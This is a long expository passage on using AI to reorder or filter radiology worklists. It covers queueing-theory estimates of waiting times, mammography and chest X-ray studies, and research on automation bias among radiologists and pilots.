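Filtered lists might tire radiologists more than full lists, but this is a conjecture, and shorter sessions might prevent the extra fatigue. The study by Gommers and colleagues included a small, unintended test of this, a run of 22 consecutive cancers. Accuracy over the whole session was about the same as in random order, but 22 examinations take only about ten minutes, which is too short to show much about a working day. The English and Norwegian results don't test the conjecture either, because those radiologists were reading full lists with plenty of easy cases.

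There is better evidence that the rest of the list influences how a radiologist judges an image. The Dutch radiologists rated the density of the same breasts differently depending on the order, and the English readers became less willing to recall women as a session went on. The effect of months without easy normals is harder to predict. The higher prevalence might lead radiologists to recall too many women, or a mildly suspicious mammogram might look harmless beside many worse ones, leading them to recall too few.

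A hospital could protect against both by returning some of the cleared cases to the list. In the worked example, returning 5% of them would reduce the time saved from 39% to 37%. It is not known whether returning 5% would keep radiologists well calibrated.

A filter would also leave each reader with fewer cases. England requires its screening readers to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and the median reader in CO-OPS read 5,640. A filter that removed 65% would leave that reader with about 2,000. To reach 5,000, each reader would need the remaining cases from about 14,300 women. A screening service would have to employ fewer readers, lower the minimum or count the remaining cases differently. These figures don't show whether reading 2,000 harder cases maintains a reader's skill as well as reading 5,640 ordinary ones.

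Sorting or filtering mammograms may affect trainees most, because they are still learning how much normal breasts vary. Sorting can already change what less experienced radiologists see. Gommers notes that in the Swedish MASAI trial, only experienced radiologists received the lists of lower-scoring mammograms that a single person would read. In the Singapore study, AI cut the time spent on mammograms without cancer by 35% for junior residents, from 67 seconds to 43, and by 21% for consultants. The residents may have learned less from each normal mammogram, but reading times don't measure learning. A hospital that uses a filter could have trainees practice on old mammograms from healthy women, and it would already know which of them later developed cancer.

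## Moving urgent cases up the queue

Reordering can help urgent patients a lot in a department with a long queue, but hardly at all where radiologists open most scans within minutes.

### A queue with two classes

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes how busy a department is by its traffic intensity (ρ), the share of time the reader is busy:

ρ = cases arriving per minute × minutes per case ÷ number of readers

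Suppose one radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes a case, and 4.8 cases arrive per hour. The radiologist is busy for 48 minutes of each hour, so ρ is 0.8. Cases still have to wait, because they arrive at random and some take much longer to read than others. The usual model assumes that reading times and the gaps between arrivals both follow an exponential distribution, with many short values and a few long ones. The average wait before the radiologist opens a case is then:

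wait without AI = ρ × reading time ÷ (1 − ρ)

In this example, it is 0.8 × 10 ÷ 0.2 = 40 minutes.

Now suppose that one case in ten has an urgent condition, and that an AI looks for it with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%. These are the average figures for 82 triage devices cleared in the United States, according to Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. Out of 100 cases, the AI flags 9.5 urgent ones and 9.9 others. The radiologist reads flagged cases first but always finishes the case in hand. Flagged cases make up 19.4% of the work, so they occupy the radiologist for 0.194 × 0.8 = 15.5% of the time (ρ₊). For equal reading times, the general formulas in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* simplify to:

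wait if flagged = ρ × reading time ÷ (1 − ρ₊) = 8 ÷ 0.845 = 9.5 minutes

wait if not flagged = wait without AI ÷ (1 − ρ₊) = 40 ÷ 0.845 = 47 minutes

The 8 minutes in the first formula is the average time a new case waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. The radiologist has an 80% chance of being busy, in which case the current reading has an average of 10 minutes left. This average is 10 minutes rather than 5 because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long reading than a short one.

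The average wait over all cases is still 40 minutes, so flagged cases wait less only because the others wait longer. Patients with the urgent condition wait 11 minutes on average, 29 fewer than without AI. But the AI misses one in 20 of these patients, and they wait 47 minutes, about seven minutes longer than without AI.

The next table repeats the calculation for quieter and busier departments.

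| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Wait without AI | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged | Extra wait for a missed urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 min | 3.2 min | 4.6 min | 0.3 min |
| 50% | 10 min | 5.5 min | 11 min | 1 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 9.5 min | 47 min | 7 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 11 min | 109 min | 19 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 12 min | 233 min | 43 min |

When the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, flagging a case saves about a minute, because other cases are rarely waiting. In a very busy department, it saves hours. However, the departments that benefit most from reordering are also those where a missed case is delayed the most.

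The delay also depends on how many cases the AI flags. In this example, half of the flags are false alarms. Lowering the cut-off catches more urgent cases but puts more false alarms ahead of them. An AI that flagged every case would leave the queue in its original order.

### Interrupting the case in hand

The worked example gives smaller time savings from AI than the best-known published model, which uses the same reading time, prevalence and AI accuracy. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average time saved for patients with the urgent condition rises from about two minutes at a traffic intensity of 0.3 to about an hour at 0.8. The formulas above give one minute and 29 minutes at the same intensities.

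The main difference is that their radiologist drops an unflagged case as soon as a flagged one arrives, and returns to it later. A flagged case then waits only for other flagged cases:

wait if flagged, with interruption = ρ₊ × reading time ÷ (1 − ρ₊) = 1.8 minutes

Unflagged cases wait 49 minutes, including the interruptions. Urgent patients save an average of 36 minutes at an intensity of 0.8 and about three minutes at 0.3.

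A chart in the 2023 paper also shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes at an intensity of 0.8. The figure of "about an hour" in the paper's text can't be right for that intensity, since patients wait only 40 minutes without AI. With interruption, the saving reaches an hour at an intensity of about 0.87.

In the 2024 version of the model, Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the case they are reading before starting an urgent one. The researchers still assume that radiologists interrupt their reading, because evaluations of these devices assume the same. This assumption gives the largest possible time saving, so a hospital whose radiologists don't interrupt their reading should expect a smaller one.

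Their model also covers departments with more than one radiologist. If two radiologists share a list with twice as many cases, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait without AI falls from 40 minutes to about 18 because a new case goes to whoever is free first. This leaves less time for AI to save, which is one reason they find triage most effective in busy, short-staffed departments.

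### Several AI tools on one list

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 triage devices, most of which check for a single condition. A hospital that buys several has to decide how to rank the cases they flag. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* models this for brain scans of patients with three kinds of stroke: a blocked large artery, a subdural hemorrhage (bleeding under the tough outer lining of the brain) and a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding closer to the brain's surface). In the model, one AI checks for blocked arteries and another for subdural hemorrhages, but neither checks for subarachnoid hemorrhages.

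The model has one radiologist, who takes 30 minutes a scan. At an intensity of 0.8, everyone waits an average of two hours without AI. Putting the study's inputs into the formulas without interruption gives these average waits:

| | No AI | AI for blocked arteries only | Both AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 120 min | 33 min | 38 min |
| Subdural hemorrhage | 120 min | 126 min | 37 min |
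| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | 120 min | 126 min | 139 min |

The second tool greatly helps patients with subdural hemorrhages and adds only about five minutes to the wait for those with blocked arteries. Patients with subarachnoid hemorrhages wait 19 minutes longer than they would without AI. The researchers ranked their condition as more urgent than a subdural hemorrhage, but they wait more than 100 minutes longer than subdural patients because no tool is designed to detect it.

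A hospital can also rank the flagged cases, so that the radiologist reads suspected blocked arteries before suspected subdural hemorrhages. This saves more time for the first group and less for the second, but makes almost no difference to patients with subarachnoid hemorrhages, whose scans are mostly read after both. A subdural tool with more false alarms would help these patients, because it would flag some of their scans by mistake.

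The ranking of the three conditions and the mix of scans were hypothetical. The researchers checked their formulas against simulations but had no data from a hospital running several tools. Their results still show that a study of only the conditions an AI looks for can find large time savings and miss the patients who wait longer as a result.

### CT scans for lung clots

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared real waiting times before and after one American academic hospital introduced one AI tool, which moved scans with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, up the queue. The study covered 11,252 chest CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism. Radiologists read 4,694 of them before the hospital introduced the tool and 6,558 afterward. The researchers measured the average time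 from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report for patients who did have a clot.

| | Before AI | With AI | Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am–5 pm | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

Queueing theory predicts this pattern. A new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. With three radiologists and an average reading time of about six minutes, the traffic intensity was about 0.95 in working hours and 0.64 outside them.

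The agreement is less convincing because the records did not show how many radiologists were available. The department usually had three or four. The predictions in the table assume three, and with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours. The confidence intervals are also wide. The measured savings in the two periods differ by 19 minutes, but the uncertainty range for that difference is about −2 to 41 minutes.

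A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes either. The AI came into use around the end of 2019, so most of the second period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers also had to exclude 5,327 scans, nearly a third of the original set, because staff had entered scan completion times that were later than the report times.

Other hospitals have had very different results with similar tools. Thompson and colleagues list savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes for suspected clots, but only the 12-minute saving was statistically significant. For clots found by chance on scans done for other reasons, one hospital cut the median time to report from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148, while another found no significant change. Differences in queue length could explain much of this, because moving a scan up the queue saves far more time if it would otherwise wait for days than if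 a radiologist would open it within the hour.

Even a large time saving may not come from reordering. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and then again at least four weeks later from a list sorted by AI. The average time from the start of a session to the finished report fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays. But it also fell from 826 to 88 for normal ones, and reordering alone can't shorten everyone's wait. In the second session an AI also drafted the reports, which cut the median reporting time from two minutes to about half a minute. The effect of sorting is easier to see within the second session, where the average turnaround for critical X-rays was about half that for normal ones.

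### Same-day reading of high-risk mammograms

American women often go home after a screening mammogram and learn days later that they need more tests. Reading every mammogram while the woman waits would avoid this, but is hard to organize. AI can instead pick out a few mammograms for immediate reading.

*Prospective Evaluation of AI Risk Stratification for Triaging Expedited Screening Mammogram Interpretation* tested moving high-risk women up the queue at a hospital serving low-income patients in an American city. The AI, Mirai, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, and the researchers set its cut-off to pick out roughly the 10% at highest risk. On certain days, they offered these women an immediate reading and, if the radiologist wanted more images, further tests the same day. Of the 100 women who agreed, 94 had an immediate reading. Thirty-one needed more imaging,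 26 of them had it that day, and six turned out to have cancer.

| Median time from screening | High-risk women offered immediate reading | High-risk women on other days |
|---|---|---|
| To the screening result | 13 minutes | 192 minutes |
| To further imaging | 1.3 hours | 36 days |
| To biopsy | 20 days | 59 days |

Moving the mammogram to the front of the reading queue saved about three hours, while having a same-day appointment for further imaging saved five weeks. A clinic that reordered its list without keeping such appointments free would therefore help these women little. Mirai did not flag 858 other women screened on the same days, so they got no faster service. The reported detection rates imply that two of them had cancer.

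With a more selective AI, clinics would need fewer open appointments. Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis, and her colleagues ran two commercial AI systems on 3,468 past screening examinations, as reported in AuntMinnie's *AI triage flags half of screen-detected cancers in top 2% of scans*. For each system, the 2% of examinations with the highest scores, about 69 women, included half of the cancers that screening had found and 16 to 19 of the 213 women whom radiologists had recalled. So about one in seven of the women asked to wait would have had cancer, and around 50 would have waited only to hear that their results were normal.

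Half of the cancers was only ten out of 20, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The study used past examinations, so nobody's mammogram was actually read sooner. Moving such a small group to the front hardly delays anyone else. At an intensity of 0.8, the formula for unflagged cases shows that moving 2% of a list to the front makes the rest wait less than 2% longer, compared with 11% longer if the AI flags one case in eight, as Mirai did.

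### Urgent cases at the back of the queue

Very little is known about what happens to patients whose urgent condition the AI misses. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on brain scans published up to September 2021 and found only two sound studies of AI used to reorder a list. Both reported that flagged scans were read sooner, and in one the median time fell from 512 minutes to 19. Neither examined how long unflagged scans waited or whether the delay harmed anyone. The lung-clot study does not show this either, because it reports one average for all patients with clots, whether or not the AI flagged them.

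Simulations give some idea of the delays. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) modeled a German university hospital where an AI sorted chest X-rays by the most urgent of eight findings. They simulated about a million X-rays and included the reading itself in the time to report.

| Order of reading | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Normal X-ray, average |
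|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 min | 890 min | 80 min |
| AI | 36 min | 1,178 min | 114 min |
| AI with a limit on waiting | 39 min | 979 min | 114 min |
| AI that makes no mistakes | 30 min | 320 min | 132 min |

The AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs. If it found nothing else on the X-ray, the patient went to the back of the queue with the normal cases, and the longest wait was nearly 20 hours. With a lower cut-off, it missed only 5%, but the longest wait rose to about 21.5 hours (1,293 minutes). A single missed case is enough to set the maximum when the queue is long, and the extra false alarms put more patients ahead of it.

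The typical delay may be much smaller than these extremes, especially with a tool that looks for one rare condition. In the lung-clot study, clots appeared in 0.3% of everything the radiologists read, and the AI would have flagged about 0.5%. By the formula, a patient with a missed clot would wait only about half a percent longer. The delay becomes substantial when flagged cases take up much of the radiologists' time, either because one AI looks for many findings, as in the German simulation, or because several tools flag cases on the same list.

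The harm from a delay depends on the condition. For strokes caused by a blocked artery, Thompson and colleagues use an estimate that 3.9% of patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated. In the first worked example, 95 of 100 such patients would gain about 30 minutes and five would lose seven. If treatment times shifted by the same amounts and the estimate held in both directions, seven or eight patients would have less disability and about 0.1 would have more. Faster reading can lead to faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a group of stroke patients in whom AI was associated with alerting the stroke team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure 23 minutes sooner.

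This calculation favors reordering by a wide margin, but it uses average delays and counts only the condition the AI looks for. It also assumes that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before.

The simplest protection is a limit on waiting, tested by Baltruschat and colleagues, that moves any X-ray to the front once it has waited too long. It removed most of the increase in the longest wait for a collapsed lung and added only three minutes to the average wait. If the limit is too short, most of the list would reach top priority and the sorting would stop working.

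Another approach trains the AI to rank cases by the harm of making them wait. Many systems pick the most likely diagnosis and then look up its priority, so an X-ray with a 30% chance of showing a collapsed lung and a 70% chance of showing nothing wrong may go to the back of the queue. Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem trained an AI to choose the priority directly, treating long waits as much more harmful for urgent patients than for routine ones. In a simulation with 112,120 chest X-rays, this reduced the total estimated harm from waiting by more than 30%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026). The two methods performed equally well only if the AI's diagnoses were always right.

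## Cases the human never sees or never checks

If the AI misses a patient's disease, reordering protects the patient only if the radiologist still looks carefully when the case comes up, while under rule-out no one looks at the case.

Psychologists studying automated cockpits in the 1990s named two errors people make when using a fallible aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumor because the AI did not mark it, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. A radiologist who accepts the AI's "normal" label on an image with a tumor makes both errors at once. Pre-screening adds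 a kind of omission that the cockpit studies did not include, in which the system never passes the case to a human.

### Students with a fallible cockpit computer

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether having an automated aid makes people miss events they would otherwise catch. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched four gauges and a map, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the computer sometimes wasn't.

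Each student faced 100 events. The computer handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of events that students noticed or dealt with correctly. The "about 6" is the total minus the other rows.

| Events | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced correctly (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Not announced (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
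| Announced with a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. The students with the computer still did better overall, because it helped them with the other 88 events. A hospital that measured only total accuracy would see an improvement but not the new errors. Students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more of the unannounced events.

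These events were all visible on the screen, so students with the computer could still notice more than half of them. They would have noticed none if the computer had worked like a filter and hidden the gauges and map until it had something to announce.

Professional pilots also follow false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they wrote afterward that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to remember seeing expected signs that had not been there. A hospital therefore can't rely on asking its radiologists how carefully they check the cases the AI has passed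 over.

### Three ways to miss what the AI missed

| Omission | What happens | Who could catch it during reading | Who could catch it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed case | The AI reports the case as normal and nobody opens it | Nobody | A doctor who sees the patient with symptoms, the reader of the next scan, or a reviewer if the hospital checks a sample |
| Unflagged case | A radiologist opens the case but reads it less carefully | That radiologist, or a second reader if there is one | The same people |
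| Unchecked finding | A radiologist reads the case for one condition and assumes that the AI has covered the others | That radiologist, a second reader, or another AI that looks for the finding | The same people, and anyone who reopens the image for a different reason |

Most triage devices look for a single condition, so other findings may go unchecked. A radiologist may take the absence of an alert to mean that a brain scan is clear, when the software checked only for blocked arteries. Even without AI, people overlook things they aren't looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to report it.

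AI can narrow attention further. In an eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They also detected cancer more accurately, so the narrower search helped on average, but it would do harm when the cancer was outside the flagged areas. People may also search less before they see any marks. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first look if they knew the software would show its marks afterward.

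Training and warnings change how a person looks at an image, so they could reduce omissions only where somebody has the image open, as with unflagged cases and unchecked findings. Removed cases never reach a radiologist, so a hospital can prevent omissions there only by changing the filter, for example by lowering the cut-off or sending some groups of patients straight to a radiologist.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

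Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how often experienced readers overlook cancers that an AI has missed. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with marks from a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen a set with many AI errors:

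- 26 cancers that the AI marked
- 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark
- 14 healthy cases that the AI marked by mistake
- 6 healthy cases that the AI left unmarked

Of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, a typical reader found ten without AI and five or six with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second on these cancers with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' explanation that readers searched with less effort and paused less often. But the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it, which would call for a different remedy than less searching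 would.

Readers also became less likely to recall healthy women. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI marked by mistake, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It would have fallen if readers had followed the AI. Readers seem to have required more evidence for a recall in the second round, as the Karolinska readers did with AI advice. In both studies, the reading with AI always came second, which may explain part of the change.

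The drop may be larger or smaller in everyday screening. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, and the study had only ten readers, who had little experience of working with AI. Long experience with a better AI might make readers trust it more. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

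Taib and colleagues want vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. The obvious way to do this is to mark more areas, but mammograms with more marks take longer to read. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

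### Wrong prompts, missing prompts and messages

Few radiologists have time for long experiments, so Kunar, Watson and colleagues at the University of Warwick trained volunteers to find cancers pasted into real mammograms. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, 24 volunteers searched 5,000 images, 2% of which contained a cancer. A red box, imitating a software prompt, surrounded 60% of the cancers. For another 20% the box was in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% had no box.

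| Prompt | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 25.8% |
| No boxes on any image (separate experiment) | 10.2% |

Volunteers using the software missed far more cancers when an expected box did not appear than other volunteers missed without the software. Over all the cancers, those with the software missed 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.2% missed without it. At these miss rates, software that either marked a cancer correctly or marked nothing would have to mark about 77% of cancers for its users to miss no more than people working without it. The real figure might be higher, because people may rely more on software that is right more often.

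When half of the images contained a cancer, volunteers missed less than 3% of the cancers wherever the box was. The harm from a missing prompt appeared when cancers were rare, and cancers are especially rare among the cases that an AI scores as normal.

Kunar tested whether it helps to show the boxes only after the volunteers have given a first answer. With cancer in 10% of images, the share of cancers missed fell from 29% to 21%. The improvement came from cancers outside a misplaced box. Detection of cancers without a box did not improve significantly, and volunteers missed more of the correctly boxed ones (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer. Pesapane recommends in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that radiologists form their own reading before opening the AI's. Kunar's result supports this for misplaced boxes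 but not for missing ones.

Another series of Warwick experiments, with 152 volunteers, replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram. Two versions showed a message only for suspicious images, either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other two also labelled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when suspicious images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. They relied on the software more when every image had a message.

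Leaving an image unlabeled therefore seems safer than telling the reader that it shows no cancer. But the volunteers who saw only "Cancer Likely" messages missed more of the cancers with a message than of those without one, and the researchers could not explain why. The study also had no group that saw no messages at all.

### Limits of training and warnings

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested two warnings on volunteers who searched images for cancer with the help of computer-drawn boxes. The mild warning, that using the boxes incorrectly could cause them to miss a cancer, had no measurable effect. The strong warning was that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. When half of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced misses for cancers outside a misplaced box but not for cancers in images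 with no box. When one image in ten contained a cancer, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

Training had a similar effect in a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students. Students who learned about omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors, averaging 2.6 out of six instead of 3.8. But Skitka reports that the training had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.9 out of six. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction reduced neither kind of error.

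A second crew member did not help either. Similarly, in breast screening programs where both readers see the same AI output, the second reader may overlook the same unmarked cancer as the first. The comparison is loose, because the students' co-pilots sat beside the pilot and had arithmetic problems to solve, while two radiologists usually read independently.

These results suggest that warnings make people doubt an aid's advice, but don't make them search harder where it gives none. Warnings don't always create doubt, either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice after being told that the system was unreliable.

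A sense of personal responsibility may matter more than instructions. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, so it is unclear whether a hospital could make its staff feel accountable.

A warning about a particular case might work better than a general one. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented in December 2026, that shows radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of each mammogram is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. These accuracy figures don't show whether radiologists searched harder when the AI's reading was rated as unreliable. The system also can't help when the AI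 classifies a cancer as normal with high confidence.

### Removing a case or labeling it normal

If radiologists usually accept a "normal" label, a hospital that has them read the labeled cases pays for a check that protects few patients. It may also choose a riskier cut-off because it is counting on that check. This supports an argument that removing these cases from human review is safer, because when everyone knows the AI decides alone, the hospital has a stronger reason to demand very high sensitivity.

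At the same cut-off, however, removal can't find more of the cancers that the AI missed than human review does, because no one reads the removed cases. Taib and colleagues' readers still found 39% of the cancers that the AI had not marked. At that rate, if an AI labels ten cancers as normal, about six go undetected. Removal would be safer only if the hospital used a more cautious cut-off, at which the AI cleared fewer than six of those ten cancers.

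The value of the human check also depends on how many abnormal cases the AI clears. The next table applies the readers' results, with and without AI, to the two filters from the earlier table of 10,000 cases. The breast filter clears 6,463 mammograms, 1.8 of which show cancer, and the chest filter clears 1,420 X-rays, 70 of which are abnormal.

| What happens to the cleared cases | Cancers found, out of 1.8 | Mammograms read per cancer found | Abnormal X-rays found, out of 70 | X-rays read per abnormal one found |
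|---|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads them without seeing the AI's result | 1.3 | 5,000 | 50 | 29 |
| A radiologist reads them with the AI's result on the screen | 0.7 | 9,200 | 27 | 52 |
| Nobody reads them | 0 | – | 0 | – |

German radiologists spent 39 seconds on each mammogram tagged as normal. At that rate, reading the cleared mammograms with the AI's result on the screen would take about 100 hours for each cancer found. A screening program might well find more cancers by spending those hours on something else. For the chest filter, one reading in 52 would find an abnormality, so skipping these readings is much harder to justify, although most of the findings might be minor.

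The table probably overstates how well human readers perform, because people miss more when targets are rare. Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer, compared with one in 3,600 of those the breast filter clears. The percentages may also differ for chest X-rays.

The main reply to the argument for removal is that some readers, especially experienced ones, do overrule the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 were wrong.

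| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings without a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted a wrong suggestion almost half the time, more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Not every wrong suggestion is a wrong "normal", so these figures don't directly give the share of cancers the AI missed that the radiologists would catch. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern for false alarms. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while it stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

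People may also defer less when they have already committed to an answer. The 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* first estimated the share of tumor cells in each image without AI. When they later saw the AI's estimates, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial judgment in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Estimating the share of tumor cells is very different from finding a cancer, so the 7% can't be compared with the figures for mammograms.

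If a hospital keeps a human check on cleared cases, it therefore matters who does the checking. Less experienced staff are the least likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong, but some researchers have suggested giving them the negative cases because most of those cases are normal. The MASAI trial used experienced radiologists instead.

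## Evidence from chest X-rays reported by AI as normal

Nearly all the research on AI clearing chest X-rays uses images that radiologists have also read, so researchers can count what a filter would have missed without leaving any patient's X-ray unread. They have found few serious misses, but the miss rate depends on how carefully the cleared X-rays were checked and which total the misses were divided by.

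### Studies in which experts reread every X-ray

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ChestLink, which has European certification for this use, on X-rays from 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Three chest radiologists reread every X-ray to establish the correct answer, and judged 429 normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 with critical findings. ChestLink reported 130 (8.5%) as normal. Ten of these were abnormal, including one with a critical finding, a faint sign of pneumonia.

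The paper's headline figure of 28% is the share of normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared (120 of 429). Most patients had abnormal X-rays, so those 120 made up only 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* puts this second share at 11.6% for outpatients and 6.2% for other patients. The article credits the work to "Andersen and colleagues", after the last author, so readers can easily mistake it for a report on a separate study.

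Plesner's group then compared cut-offs in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They adapted a commercial AI tool that was not sold for this purpose and ran it on X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists sorted the X-rays into 1,231 "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable" ones. An unremarkable X-ray could include minor findings from an agreed list. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

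| AI sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared, out of 730 | Remarkable X-rays missed, out of 1,231 | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays but misses 11 more remarkable ones, or 15 cleared for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only three or four for each extra miss, so a hospital would have little reason to do it. The researchers set these cut-offs using the same X-rays they used to measure the results, so a hospital that adopted one would probably get a different sensitivity. The 99.9% figure is based on a single missed X-ray.

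In the Dutch study by Schalekamp and colleagues, the share of completely normal X-rays was similar to that in the 2023 Danish study (29%), but the AI cleared 53% of them at the cautious cut-off. The researchers estimate that this would reduce the reporting workload by 15%. They divided the 314 cleared X-rays by 2,080, a total that includes X-rays the filter could not handle, such as those taken at the bedside.

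The AI's clearest error was missing the mass at the root of the lung, possibly because it looks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. The Dutch radiologists classed 1% of X-rays as critical and the Danish radiologists 40%, so the Danish category is closer to the Dutch "urgent" and "critical" categories combined, which made up 31%.

### Whether AI misses worse things than radiologists do

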